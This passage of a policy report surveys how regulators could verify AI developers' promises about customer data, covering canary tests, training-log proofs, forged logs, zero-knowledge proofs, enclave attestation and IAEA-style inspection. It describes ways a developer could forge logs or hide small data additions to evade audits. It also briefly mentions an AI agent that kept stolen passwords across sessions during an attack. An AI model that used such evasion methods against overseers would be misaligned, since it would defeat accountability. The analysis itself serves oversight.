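An inspector can make a negative result more informative by including a control. Developers admit to training on many consumer chats, so the inspector could plant one set of canaries in consumer accounts that allow training and another in business accounts that don't. If only the consumer canaries rank high, filtering and weak memorisation are much less likely to explain the negative result for the business accounts, provided that the developer processes both kinds of chat in the same way. If neither set ranks high, the inspector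 learns nothing about whether the developer kept its promise.

### Checking the record of a training run

In proof of learning, a method Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer keeps a log of the training run. The log contains checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), the batch of data used at each step, and the settings. A verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded batch, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. The verifier allows a small difference because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. Jia and colleagues designed the method to help developers prove they own a model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes using it to check that a developer trained only on the data it declared, but notes that commercial concerns may make developers reluctant to reveal their logs.

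Checking what data a developer used is harder than checking who owns a model, because the developer has every checkpoint and plenty of time to prepare a false log. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests for this situation. The developer gives the inspector a training transcript containing the data, the code and the checkpoints.

One test relies on short-term memorisation. For a text d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

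M(d, W) = average loss on texts held out of training − loss on d.

This value tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, and then fades. If the transcript places d between checkpoints 8 and 9 but the value does not peak at checkpoint 9, the transcript does not match the checkpoints. The test needed only 1% of the data to expose invented checkpoints.

A second safeguard prevents the developer from choosing a convenient order for the data. The developer computes a hash of every item, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the item changes at all. It then combines the hashes into a seed:

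s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where H is the hash function, ∘ joins the pieces together, and r is a number that the developer picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. A developer who later removed one chat from the declared dataset would get a different seed and therefore a completely different order, which would no longer match the checkpoints.

Running the new tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Retraining suspicious segments takes additional computation, and the inspector needs suitable hardware. Choi and colleagues tried the methods on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters.

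Undeclared data was the hardest to catch, and it matters most for a promise of separation. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one of the 18 segments of a GPT-2 run, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data consisting of computer code. The memorisation test did not detect the addition, because an inspector can test only the texts that appear in the transcript. But the weights had changed unusually much in that segment, and retraining the segment exposed the discrepancy.

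A smaller addition within a few segments would escape these tests. If it left no unusual jump in the weights, an inspector who retrained two of the 18 segments at random would have only a one in nine chance of even choosing the right one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their protocol can't yet detect copyright violations, and the same limit applies to a few thousand private chats in a dataset of billions of words. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own graded answers, because nobody can fix the data in advance.

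### Different data, same weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, identified a more basic difficulty: a developer could forge a training log to hide its use of forbidden data. At each step of training, a program calculates how each item in a batch would change the weights and applies the average change. Different batches can produce almost the same average change, so a developer could keep its real checkpoints, replace each logged batch that contains a forbidden item with one that doesn't, and still pass the check.

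In their notation, a log is a list of pairs (wᵢ, xᵢ) of weights and batches. It is valid if, at every step,

d(wᵢ₊₁, g(wᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where g is the training rule, d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the error that the inspector tolerates. Forging replaces each xᵢ with some x̃ᵢ from another dataset, leaves every wᵢ alone, and keeps the log valid.

This is provably possible because averages of large samples vary little. If single items produce updates with total variance σ², the update from a batch of b items differs from the mean by ε or more with probability at most σ²/(bε²). As b grows, this probability approaches zero, so two large batches from the same source produce nearly identical updates. In an experiment with a small network that reads handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues tried random replacement batches and kept the closest match. With batches of 1,000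 images, the error was about one millionth.

The result means that if a developer can choose its batches freely and name them afterwards, and the inspector tolerates some error, neither the final weights nor a log of weights and batches can prove in general that a particular item was absent from training. So a developer can't prove it has deleted a customer's chat from a model just by showing weights that training without the chat could have produced.

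The proof assumes that both datasets come from the same source and that batches can be very large, so the result doesn't show that any dataset can imitate any other. It also doesn't affect evidence from outside the log, such as the storage system's record of which files a job read. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines how a model's owner could use a forged log to answer an accusation based on membership inference. Such a log would be a poor answer to a strong canary result, because the developer would still have to explain why its model predicts the planted strings so well.

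Forging may also be harder in practice than the theory suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the results differ when a training step is honestly repeated. For the same digit-reading network, the difference was about one hundred-millionth on the same hardware, around 100 times smaller than the error Thudi and colleagues achieved. When a forger replaced whole batches, the errors were usually at least 10,000 times larger than those from honest repetition, so a careful inspector would notice them.

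The exception is a problem for checking data separation. When Suliman and colleagues replaced one item in a batch of 100 and trained with a low-precision number format, the forging error was sometimes no larger than ordinary noise. A developer hiding that it trained on one customer's chat would be doing much the same thing. Different hardware also makes honest errors larger, so an inspector without the developer's type of chip may have to accept a looser threshold. All these tests used models with fewer than 6 million parameters.

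Choi and colleagues' seed blocks this kind of forging, because swapping one item changes the order of the whole dataset. But the developer has to adopt the seed before training begins.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Developers would rather not hand over their data and weights, but a zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an inspector that it carried out a stated calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. The developer first issues commitments, which are short fingerprints that bind it to a specific dataset and set of weights. It then proves that the declared training steps, applied to that dataset, lead to those weights. This method is much slower than trusted hardware, but it doesn't require trust in a chip maker.

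Checking such a proof takes little computation, but producing it takes a great deal. Every intermediate number in the calculation has to go into the proof, in a form of arithmetic that AI chips handle poorly. Early systems mostly covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). When Sun, Bai and colleagues presented their method in *zkDL* (2023), they knew of no earlier one that could handle training for a network with millions of parameters.

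Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proofs have since scaled to language models with 13 billion parameters, though only for low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes another system of this type. In *zkLLMPoT*, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. This method does not require proving the training steps.

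| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, cited by Liang and colleagues | One step of full training | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA, cited by Xia and colleagues | One step of training an add-on | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of training an add-on | Language model, size not reported | 17–31 seconds |
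| zkLLMPoT | The loss on text chosen by an auditor | 1.1–13 billion parameters | 41–131 seconds, main operations only |

The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so the times are only roughly comparable. VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the training they verify. At 249 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps on one processor would take about 29 days, while the training itself would take less than an hour. An inspector using the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* could check the final proof for a whole run in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop. No system in the table proves the full training of a large language model.

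A proof about an add-on does not cover the base model, which may already have been trained on customers' chats. The inspector also has to establish what the committed dataset contains, because a proof can be valid even if the dataset is full of chats. Comparing fingerprints of the dataset's files with those of files in the chat store would find exact copies but miss summaries.

Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer could use forbidden data to find permitted batches with the same effect on the weights, and then actually train on those. Every step of the proof would be correct, even though the forbidden data determined the result. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving that a developer has removed data from a model, includes defences against two known methods of forging.

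The method of Liang and colleagues may be the most useful for checking separation promises in the near future, because it would work well with canaries. The developer would commit to its weights before seeing the inspector's 1,000 strings, and then have to prove the loss on each one. It could not report a false figure for the planted string, and the inspector would never need to hold the weights. At 131 seconds a string, the operations that Liang and colleagues timed would take about a day and a half for a 13-billion-parameter model, and a complete proof would take longer. The regulator would also have to confirm that the committed model is the one customers use.

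## Systems that let outsiders check who can reach the data

A regulator needs to confirm that customers are using the model it tested, and it also needs to know which people and programs can read customers' prompts. A provider's written access rules are weak evidence of who has access, because its administrators may be able to change or bypass them. Some providers have therefore begun to use processors that hide data from a machine's administrators and give outsiders evidence of which program is using the data.

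### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, the hardware keeps out even the core of the operating system and disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to watch a program run.

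Isolation is of little use to customers who can't tell which program is inside. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software it is running, gives them a way to find out. Suppose a biologist encrypts an unpublished draft and leaves the decryption key with a key server, a computer that hands out keys only under set conditions. The draft then becomes readable in four steps:

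1. As the AI provider's server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, including the program that will handle the draft.
2. The chip signs this hash with a private key that never leaves it. The signed statement also contains a public key that the enclave has just created.
3. The key server checks the signature and compares the hash with those of published builds, meaning finished versions of the software.
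4. If they match, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only that enclave can use it to open the draft.

If an engineer adds one line of code that copies every draft to a file, the hash changes and the key server withholds the key. In some systems, the customer's own device compares the hashes and encrypts the draft directly for the enclave.

A matching hash shows that the program is the published one, but the published program could still leak data. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the published build came from it. With a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, so a university or a regulator can rebuild the program and compare hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if one party controls the build and nobody can reproduce it, the others can't rule out a hidden function.

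### Logs that reveal deletions

Attestation covers the software on a machine, but an inspector may also want a reliable record of who opened which data. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash is computed from the entry and the previous hash, so changing any entry changes every later hash.

A simple calculation can stand in for a real hash function. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose a reviewer opens conversations 417, 522 and 388.

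| Entry | Conversation | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 417 | 0 × 31 + 417 = 417 | 417 |
| 2 | 522 | 417 × 31 + 522 = 13,449 | 449 |
| 3 | 388 | 449 × 31 + 388 = 14,307 | 307 |

The reviewer later deletes the second entry. Conversation 388 now follows 417, and 417 × 31 + 388 = 13,315, so the log ends in 315. Anyone who kept the number 307 can tell that the log has changed. Someone could easily invent a different entry that makes this toy version end in 307 again, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with a good modern hash function.

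The check works only if an outsider already has the old number, because whoever controls the log can recalculate the whole chain and present 315 as the correct ending. If Anthropic sent customers the latest hash every day, they could check that nobody had altered the access log it promised in June 2026, but they couldn't check that the log was complete.

A public transparency log lets anybody keep such hashes. Its operator usually arranges the entries in a tree, so a checker needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that an entry is among a million. Checkers also need to compare the logs they see, since a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people. AI services use these logs mainly to list software versions. A company that wanted to run a special version that copies one customer's prompts would have to list it where researchers could find it, or customers' devices would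 refuse to connect.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced a service of this kind in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that an iPhone checks that the servers' attested software appears in a public log, then encrypts each request for a small group of those servers. The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging. They delete a request after answering it and discard their storage keys whenever they restart. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, so an attacker who broke into one server could not direct a chosen person's requests to it.

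Researchers can check much of this. Apple promises to publish the software image of every production version, offers tools for running a modified copy on a Mac, and pays for reports of important flaws. It cannot remove a version from the log undetected. But it allows itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish the software, so a harmful version could run for weeks before anyone outside Apple had examined it. Apple also publishes only part of the source code, so researchers can confirm what is running but cannot rebuild it, as *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper presenting an open-source alternative, points out.

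The same paper objects that Apple both runs the service and makes the hardware that attests to it. Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, and an unaffiliated observer monitors further checks when the servers reach the data centre. Users can't repeat those inspections, so they have to trust Apple's account of the chips.

Apple answered part of this objection when it extended the service to Google's data centres in 2026, using hardware from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the attestation for components that could leak data now depends on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every machine in Google's part of the fleet. Apple said the full protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview, with research tools to follow, so early users had to take more on trust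 than the finished design would require.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes an outwardly similar system that uses enclaves on AMD processors, hardened AI chips of Google's own design, and relays that hide users' IP addresses. Google publishes the hash of each server program in a ledger before running the program.

However, Google does not publish the programs themselves, according to *OpenPcc*. An outsider can see that Google has replaced a program but not what the new one does. Google's own systems also check a server against internal reference values to determine whether it has passed attestation. They make a certain key available only after that check, and a phone trusts any server that can use the key. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

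For now, the best outside evidence is a 100-person-day review that Google commissioned from NCC Group, the firm that monitors TikTok's European data. The review, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), reports several flaws, including one in the relay that might sometimes let an attacker identify users from the timing of their traffic. The reviewers rated this flaw hard to exploit. The review covered source code that the public can't see but excluded the AMD platform and the phone apps.

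Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that data could still leak if Google "as a whole organization" decided to let it. Google could, for example, have its central authorisation system approve a modified server that copied every request. They consider this power unavoidable because whoever designs the chips can add a hidden way to extract data, and methods for computing on data without decrypting it are far too slow for modern AI. Their finding is reassuring about individual employees but gives a regulator much less help in checking whether Google itself keeps its promise.

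### Anthropic's work on confidential inference

Anthropic has published research on the same problem without promising a product. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a small program, called a loader, that decrypts prompts and passes them to the AI chips. The loader accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed, and a key server gives it keys only after attestation. The rest of the software can change often without gaining access to readable prompts.

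The design has some large gaps. A separate server decrypts each prompt and prepares it for the model before it reaches the loader, and the post does not cover that server's security. Anthropic also relies on its cloud providers to guard the buildings and to isolate the virtual machines on each computer from one another. Anthropic has published neither the programs nor their source code, so customers can evaluate the reasoning but cannot check any of the servers.

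Anthropic is also exploring key servers run by other parties. This may be the most useful idea for a regulator, because an independent server could withhold keys from any program that an outside reviewer had not approved. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a related arrangement at another AI developer, in which an attestation service run by Intel checks the evidence.

Performance is probably not the main obstacle. *OpenPcc* ran an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary Intel and NVIDIA hardware with enclave features. Its checks added less than 10% to the time the model's main calculation took, not counting any time added by the protected hardware.

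### Audits inside an enclave

Enclaves can also help when an auditor and a developer don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want to hand over its model weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, since the developer could train on them.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed that the model's developer and its auditor each encrypt their material for the same enclave. The enclave runs the test and publishes one overall result, signed together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Customers later send their prompts to an enclave that loads only a model matching the published hash, and each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audit. This addresses the risk that a company has one model tested and serves customers another.

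The Cambridge team built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and repeated the tests on ordinary hardware.

| Measure | Enclave on a CPU | Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
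| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU, the chip that normally runs these models. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times over GPUs, which matches the processor without an enclave. The lower accuracy came mainly from compressing the model to fit into memory. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with enclave features would reduce the overhead to about five times.

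The prototype would be fast and cheap enough for a test of data separation. An inspector could load the 1,000 random strings of a canary test into the enclave, where the developer couldn't discover which one the inspector had planted. If each string had 30 tokens, the test would take about four and a half hours at the prototype's speed and cost less than $2. By comparison, a zero-knowledge proof of which model produced an output would slow the model down by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

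The inspector could also have an enclave search a training dataset for customers' chats and reveal only the number of matches. The developer would still choose which dataset to load, so a search that found nothing would prove little unless the loaded dataset's hash matched that of the dataset used in training.

Two trials suggest that companies will accept this kind of inspection, at least on undemanding terms. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes one in which the nonprofit OpenMined set up an enclave for Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only code both sides had approved, and the evaluation took under two hours. The trial used GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions as stand-ins for a secret model and secret questions.

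In the other trial, outside researchers studied the video site Dailymotion without seeing its viewing data and without an enclave. They wrote their program using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed the program before letting it run on the real data. They found that the site's algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. The researchers had to assume that Dailymotion had loaded complete and accurate data. In both trials, the company could have refused any question, which makes the method much weaker against a company that wants to hide something.

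### What attestation leaves to trust

An attestation covers one program in one place, so it can't by itself verify a company's promise about data, which applies everywhere the data might go. Anthropic introduced its research with the hope that users' trust could be "cryptographically guaranteed", but a regulator who checked the signatures would still have to consider what the company does with the data elsewhere.

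An enclave can attest that its program deletes each prompt after answering, but it can't show that no other copy exists. A server that read the prompt earlier may have saved it, as may the app in which the customer typed it. Encrypting the prompt on the customer's device keeps such a server from reading it but doesn't stop the app from saving it, and the app often comes from the same company. An enclave also can't rule out other copies of a model's weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that insecure backups may defeat the protection of the weights.

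The key server needs protection too. In one example, an attacker takes over an administrator's account, edits the rule on who may decrypt the weights, and obtains them without attacking an enclave. An attacker can also run an old version of the approved software with a known flaw if that version is still on the approved list. An inspector should therefore ask who can edit the list and the rules, and examine the history of changes to both.

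These protections hold only if the chip works as its manufacturer claims and nobody has tampered with it. In autumn 2025, university researchers published several attacks that let someone with physical access to a server defeat the protection of Intel and AMD enclaves by attaching inexpensive equipment to the server's memory. In some cases, the researchers recovered the secret keys that sign attestations. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind.

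That position is reasonable for a chip maker but awkward for customers, who often want protection from the people running the data centre. Those people are best placed to attach equipment to a server. An attacker with a stolen signing key could produce a valid attestation for a machine that has no protection. Apple's rule of using two independent vendors would make one stolen key less useful. Guards, cameras and inspections still matter, but customers can't check them from a distance.

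Attestation also depends on the cryptography behind the signatures. Anyone who learned to forge them could make a false statement look exactly like a real one. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so it is unclear from the announcement whether attestation is affected.

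Even with these limits, attestation greatly reduces the number of people a customer has to trust. The Ring engineer could not have watched thousands of customers' recordings if the only software able to decrypt them had been an attested program with no viewing function. Customers would still have had to trust the chip maker, the people guarding the servers and whoever reviewed the program.

### Leaving the data with the customer

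A developer can avoid some of these problems by not holding the data. Anthropic took this approach on 1 September 2026, after business customers objected to its June retention terms. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a customer can store its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks whose rules restrict who may read certain documents.

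The system entered public beta in November, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. It was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow.

Anthropic's existing safeguards still screen each request separately, and the new system also analyses a rolling window of stored traffic for patterns across sessions and accounts. Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. When the software finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case" containing no prompts or responses for the customer's security team. No staff at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

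Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. The table assumes that a customer has turned on all three.

| Subject of the June terms | What the customer now controls | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers and export | Which of its own staff can open or copy stored conversations | That nobody at the provider reads them before storage |
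| Access log | A record of each time software reads the stored files | What the monitoring software does with the text |
| Deletion | The stored files and their keys | That the provider kept no copy after the transfer |
| Use | Little | That the text trains no model or classifier |

The customer no longer has to rely on Anthropic's promises about a small group of approved reviewers, a review tool that blocks copying, or automatic deletion after 30 days. The explicit ban on training classifiers also answers, for these customers, a question that the June terms left open. But the model still has to read each prompt to answer it, and the customer relies on the provider while it does. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment, so customers there depend on Amazon or Google for most of the promises in the right-hand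 column.

OpenAI had previewed a rival system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), customers will either store the content themselves or leave it with OpenAI, encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff do not have. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, except when images are flagged as possible child sexual abuse. It keeps those images for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

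The two systems handle a dishonest customer differently. OpenAI can use its alert to decide whether to act against an account. Anthropic sends its flags to the customer, which works well if a thief has stolen an employee's password but poorly if the customer itself is planning an attack. A developer that learns less about its customers' conversations has less information to misuse, but it is also less able to stop customers from doing harm.

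In both systems, the monitoring software has to read the conversations in decrypted form, wherever they are stored. Customers can't see whether it also sends text elsewhere. Running it in an enclave and publishing its source code would let them check, but neither company offers this in its announcement. Only eligible organisations can use these systems, so a researcher with a private account, like the one on which Mestre kept his drafts, still has to leave the data with the developer.

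## Inspection methods from arms control

An enclave can show what one program does with a customer's prompt, but not whether the company keeps another copy elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because a state can let them weigh all the uranium at one plant while secretly running another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, carried out its first inspection in 1962. Many of its methods would work for checking AI developers' promises about data, but its most basic one, measuring whether any material is missing, would not, because copying data leaves the original in place.

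### Declarations, accounts and visits

IAEA safeguards start with a state's declaration, according to the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022). Under the usual type of agreement, the state must report all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state also describes the design of each facility, and inspectors compare the description with the building.

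Each plant then keeps accounts of its material, much as a bank does for money. At the end of a period, staff measure what is there and calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 90 kg and ships 80 kg. It should have 210 kg, but staff measure 207 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Measurements are never exact, so the IAEA compares the MUF with σ, the standard deviation that measurement errors alone would produce. If σ is 2 kg and inspectors raise the alarm at 2σ, or 4 kg, a MUF of 3 kg is too small to trigger it.

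The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could build a bomb. If the measurement error has a standard deviation (σ) of 2 kg, the alarm would detect a loss of 8 kg about 98% of the time. If σ is 5 kg, it would detect that loss only about a third of the time, and the state could attribute the missing plutonium to measurement error.

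Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. Some seals monitor a loop of fibre-optic cable and log every opening. If a seal is broken, inspectors measure the contents again, because a broken seal doesn't prove that anyone took anything.

The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine visits to plants with plutonium, or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. It can make some visits without notice. At some fuel plants, the operator sends regular reports to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive on random dates to compare the plant with the latest report. The operator has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them.

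Inspectors also wipe surfaces with clean cloths and analyse the dust. A particle a few thousandths of a millimetre wide can show that somebody once handled enriched uranium in a room.

If a state's information is inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, but it must consult the state first and needs its agreement to visit additional places. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the convention's inspectorate, the OPCW, classifies chemicals by risk and can conduct both ordinary and challenge inspections. In a challenge inspection, one member state accuses another and names a site. The accused state can't refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate over what inspectors see. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

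No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The right to request one may still deter cheating, but this record suggests that a regulator shouldn't wait for accusations before it inspects.

Most of these practices have a rough counterpart for an AI developer.

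| Arms-control practice | Counterpart for data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | List of chat stores, datasets, training runs and people with access | The company may omit something |
| Material accounts | Storage records compared with the lineage graph | A copy leaves the original intact |
| Seals and cameras | Hashes of dataset files, and a gateway that reports to a monitor | Staff may find a route around the gateway |
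| Mailbox and random visits | A daily hash of the list of training jobs, checked on random days | The list may be false every day |
| Dust samples | Canaries and other tests of the finished model | A negative result proves little |
| Challenge inspection | A search of records after a specific complaint | Rivals may complain to cause trouble |

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes an AI version of special inspections. Any of four things would trigger one: computing patterns that do not match declared work, a credible report from a third party, a missed attestation report, or a training run above an agreed size. Mestre's complaint about the Copenhagen drafts might have counted as a credible third-party report, since he could identify the account and the documents. Inspectors could then have searched for those documents without opening anyone else's chats.

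### Iraq and the question of completeness

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported no diversion. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. The inspectors then found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

Iraq's agreement covered all its nuclear material, declared or not. But in routine inspections, the IAEA could visit only agreed "strategic points", and it focused on whether declared material was still in place. It had mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct, and had done much less to check whether they were complete, meaning that they included everything the state should have declared.

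In 1993, the IAEA began a reform programme to check that states' nuclear declarations were both correct and complete, which led to a model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept the protocol report on activities such as nuclear research, equipment manufacture and uranium mining. Inspectors can visit many more places and take dust samples there, usually at 24 hours' notice, and sometimes at two hours' notice or less if they are already on site.

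The IAEA now evaluates each state as a whole, using trade records, satellite images and scientific papers as well as inspections. A state must have the Additional Protocol in place before the IAEA can conclude that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and even then the agency does not claim absolute assurance.

Many checks on data promises resemble nuclear inspection before 1991 in that they focus on what the inspected party has declared. PwC tested the claims that Facebook's managers had written down. An accountant could likewise confirm that an AI developer's six declared training datasets contain no customer chats, without learning that a seventh dataset exists. To find the undeclared dataset, an inspector needs evidence that the developer didn't select, such as the storage system's own records, bills from cloud providers, or interviews with engineers who prepare data. The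 inspection also has to cover the whole corporate group, since a subsidiary could hold the dataset.

### How many checks are enough

Inspectors rarely have time to examine everything, so they choose items at random. The IAEA calculates the number of items to check, n, from the formula

n = N(1 − b^(1/d)),

and rounds up. N is the total number of items, d is the number of violations among them, and b is the accepted chance of missing them all.

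A sample of n items misses any particular violation with probability 1 − n/N, so it misses all d violations with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula approximates an exact calculation. The approximation is slightly cautious because inspectors never pick the same item twice.

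Suppose an AI developer has 10,000 data pipelines (programs that move or transform data) and the regulator accepts a 5% chance of missing every violation. The last column assumes that an inspector who examines a bad pipeline recognises the problem only half the time.

| Pipelines that break the promise | Checks needed | Checks needed if inspectors recognise half of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 296 | 591 |
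| 10 | 2,589 | 5,178 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Impossible, even by checking all 10,000 once |

If each check took an hour, one person could finish 296 in about two months, but 9,500 would take more than five years.

Nuclear inspectors can avoid the worst case because a bomb requires a minimum amount of material. If a store holds plutonium in 1,000 cans of half a kilogram each, a state must empty at least 16 cans to obtain 8 kg. By the same formula, 171 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one empty can. The state could instead take a little from many cans, but then more cans would be underweight, and inspectors could detect this by weighing some of them very precisely.

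A single pipeline, however, can copy every chat a company holds. A regulator could make data more like plutonium by limiting how much each pipeline may carry. With a technical limit of 1,000 chats per pipeline, copying 100,000 chats would require 100 pipelines, and 296 checks would probably reveal at least one of them. The limit would help against bulk copying but not against the misuse of one laboratory's drafts, which would easily fit within it.

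Random sampling is also wasteful when better information is available. If the permissions show that only 200 of the 10,000 pipelines can read the chat store, inspectors should check all 200 and sample the rest. Software such as Microsoft's Grok can check many more if the labels are correct. In any case, N includes only the pipelines on the list, so inspectors can't use the formula to work out how many the company left off.

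### Answering one question without revealing the rest

Inspectors who can go anywhere may learn secrets unrelated to the inspection, such as a uranium centrifuge design that would help another country build a bomb. The Additional Protocol therefore lets a state request managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect such secrets. The limits can also protect commercial secrets, but they must not stop inspectors from obtaining "credible assurance" that the site has no undeclared nuclear activity.

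A state can also ask the IAEA to draw an accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step in a process. Inspectors then measure what goes in and what comes out without studying the step itself. Inspectors at an AI developer could treat a training run the same way, examining the dataset files that go in and hashing the weights that come out without seeing the developer's training code.

Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect because almost any detailed measurement reveals something about the design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way for inspectors to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from weapons. The method uses an information barrier, a device that takes detailed radiation measurements but keeps them inside and shows inspectors only the answers to agreed questions, with a green light for yes and a red light for no. The questions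 might be whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than an agreed amount.

The host worries that the box secretly stores the measurements, and the inspectors worry that the host built it to show green every time. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The inspectors can also test the box on a container whose contents both sides know.

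*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Both sides would secure a small cluster of computers that could take in large amounts of data but release very little. In the strictest version, the cluster would release only whether the developer had complied. If the result was ambiguous, the two sides could agree to release more, but even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some private text. Remote attestation is another way to show both sides which test is running.

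Inspectors can learn a great deal from yes-or-no answers if they can ask as many questions as they like. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish among a million possibilities. The two sides would therefore need to agree on the questions and their number in advance.

An information barrier is probably more than a regulator needs to protect trade secrets. Regulators often see confidential business documents under a legal duty not to disclose them, and a company can seek compensation for a leak. The case for a barrier is stronger for users' chats, which contain the secrets of people who are not taking part in the inspection. An inspector who reads them intrudes on the privacy that the promise was meant to protect. A company could also use its users' privacy as an excuse to keep inspectors away from evidence against it.

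A barrier would therefore be worth the trouble for most questions about chats. A program inside the barrier could search the training data, as it could in an enclave. A person would need to read a conversation only to settle a dispute, and the customer who complained could consent to having it read.

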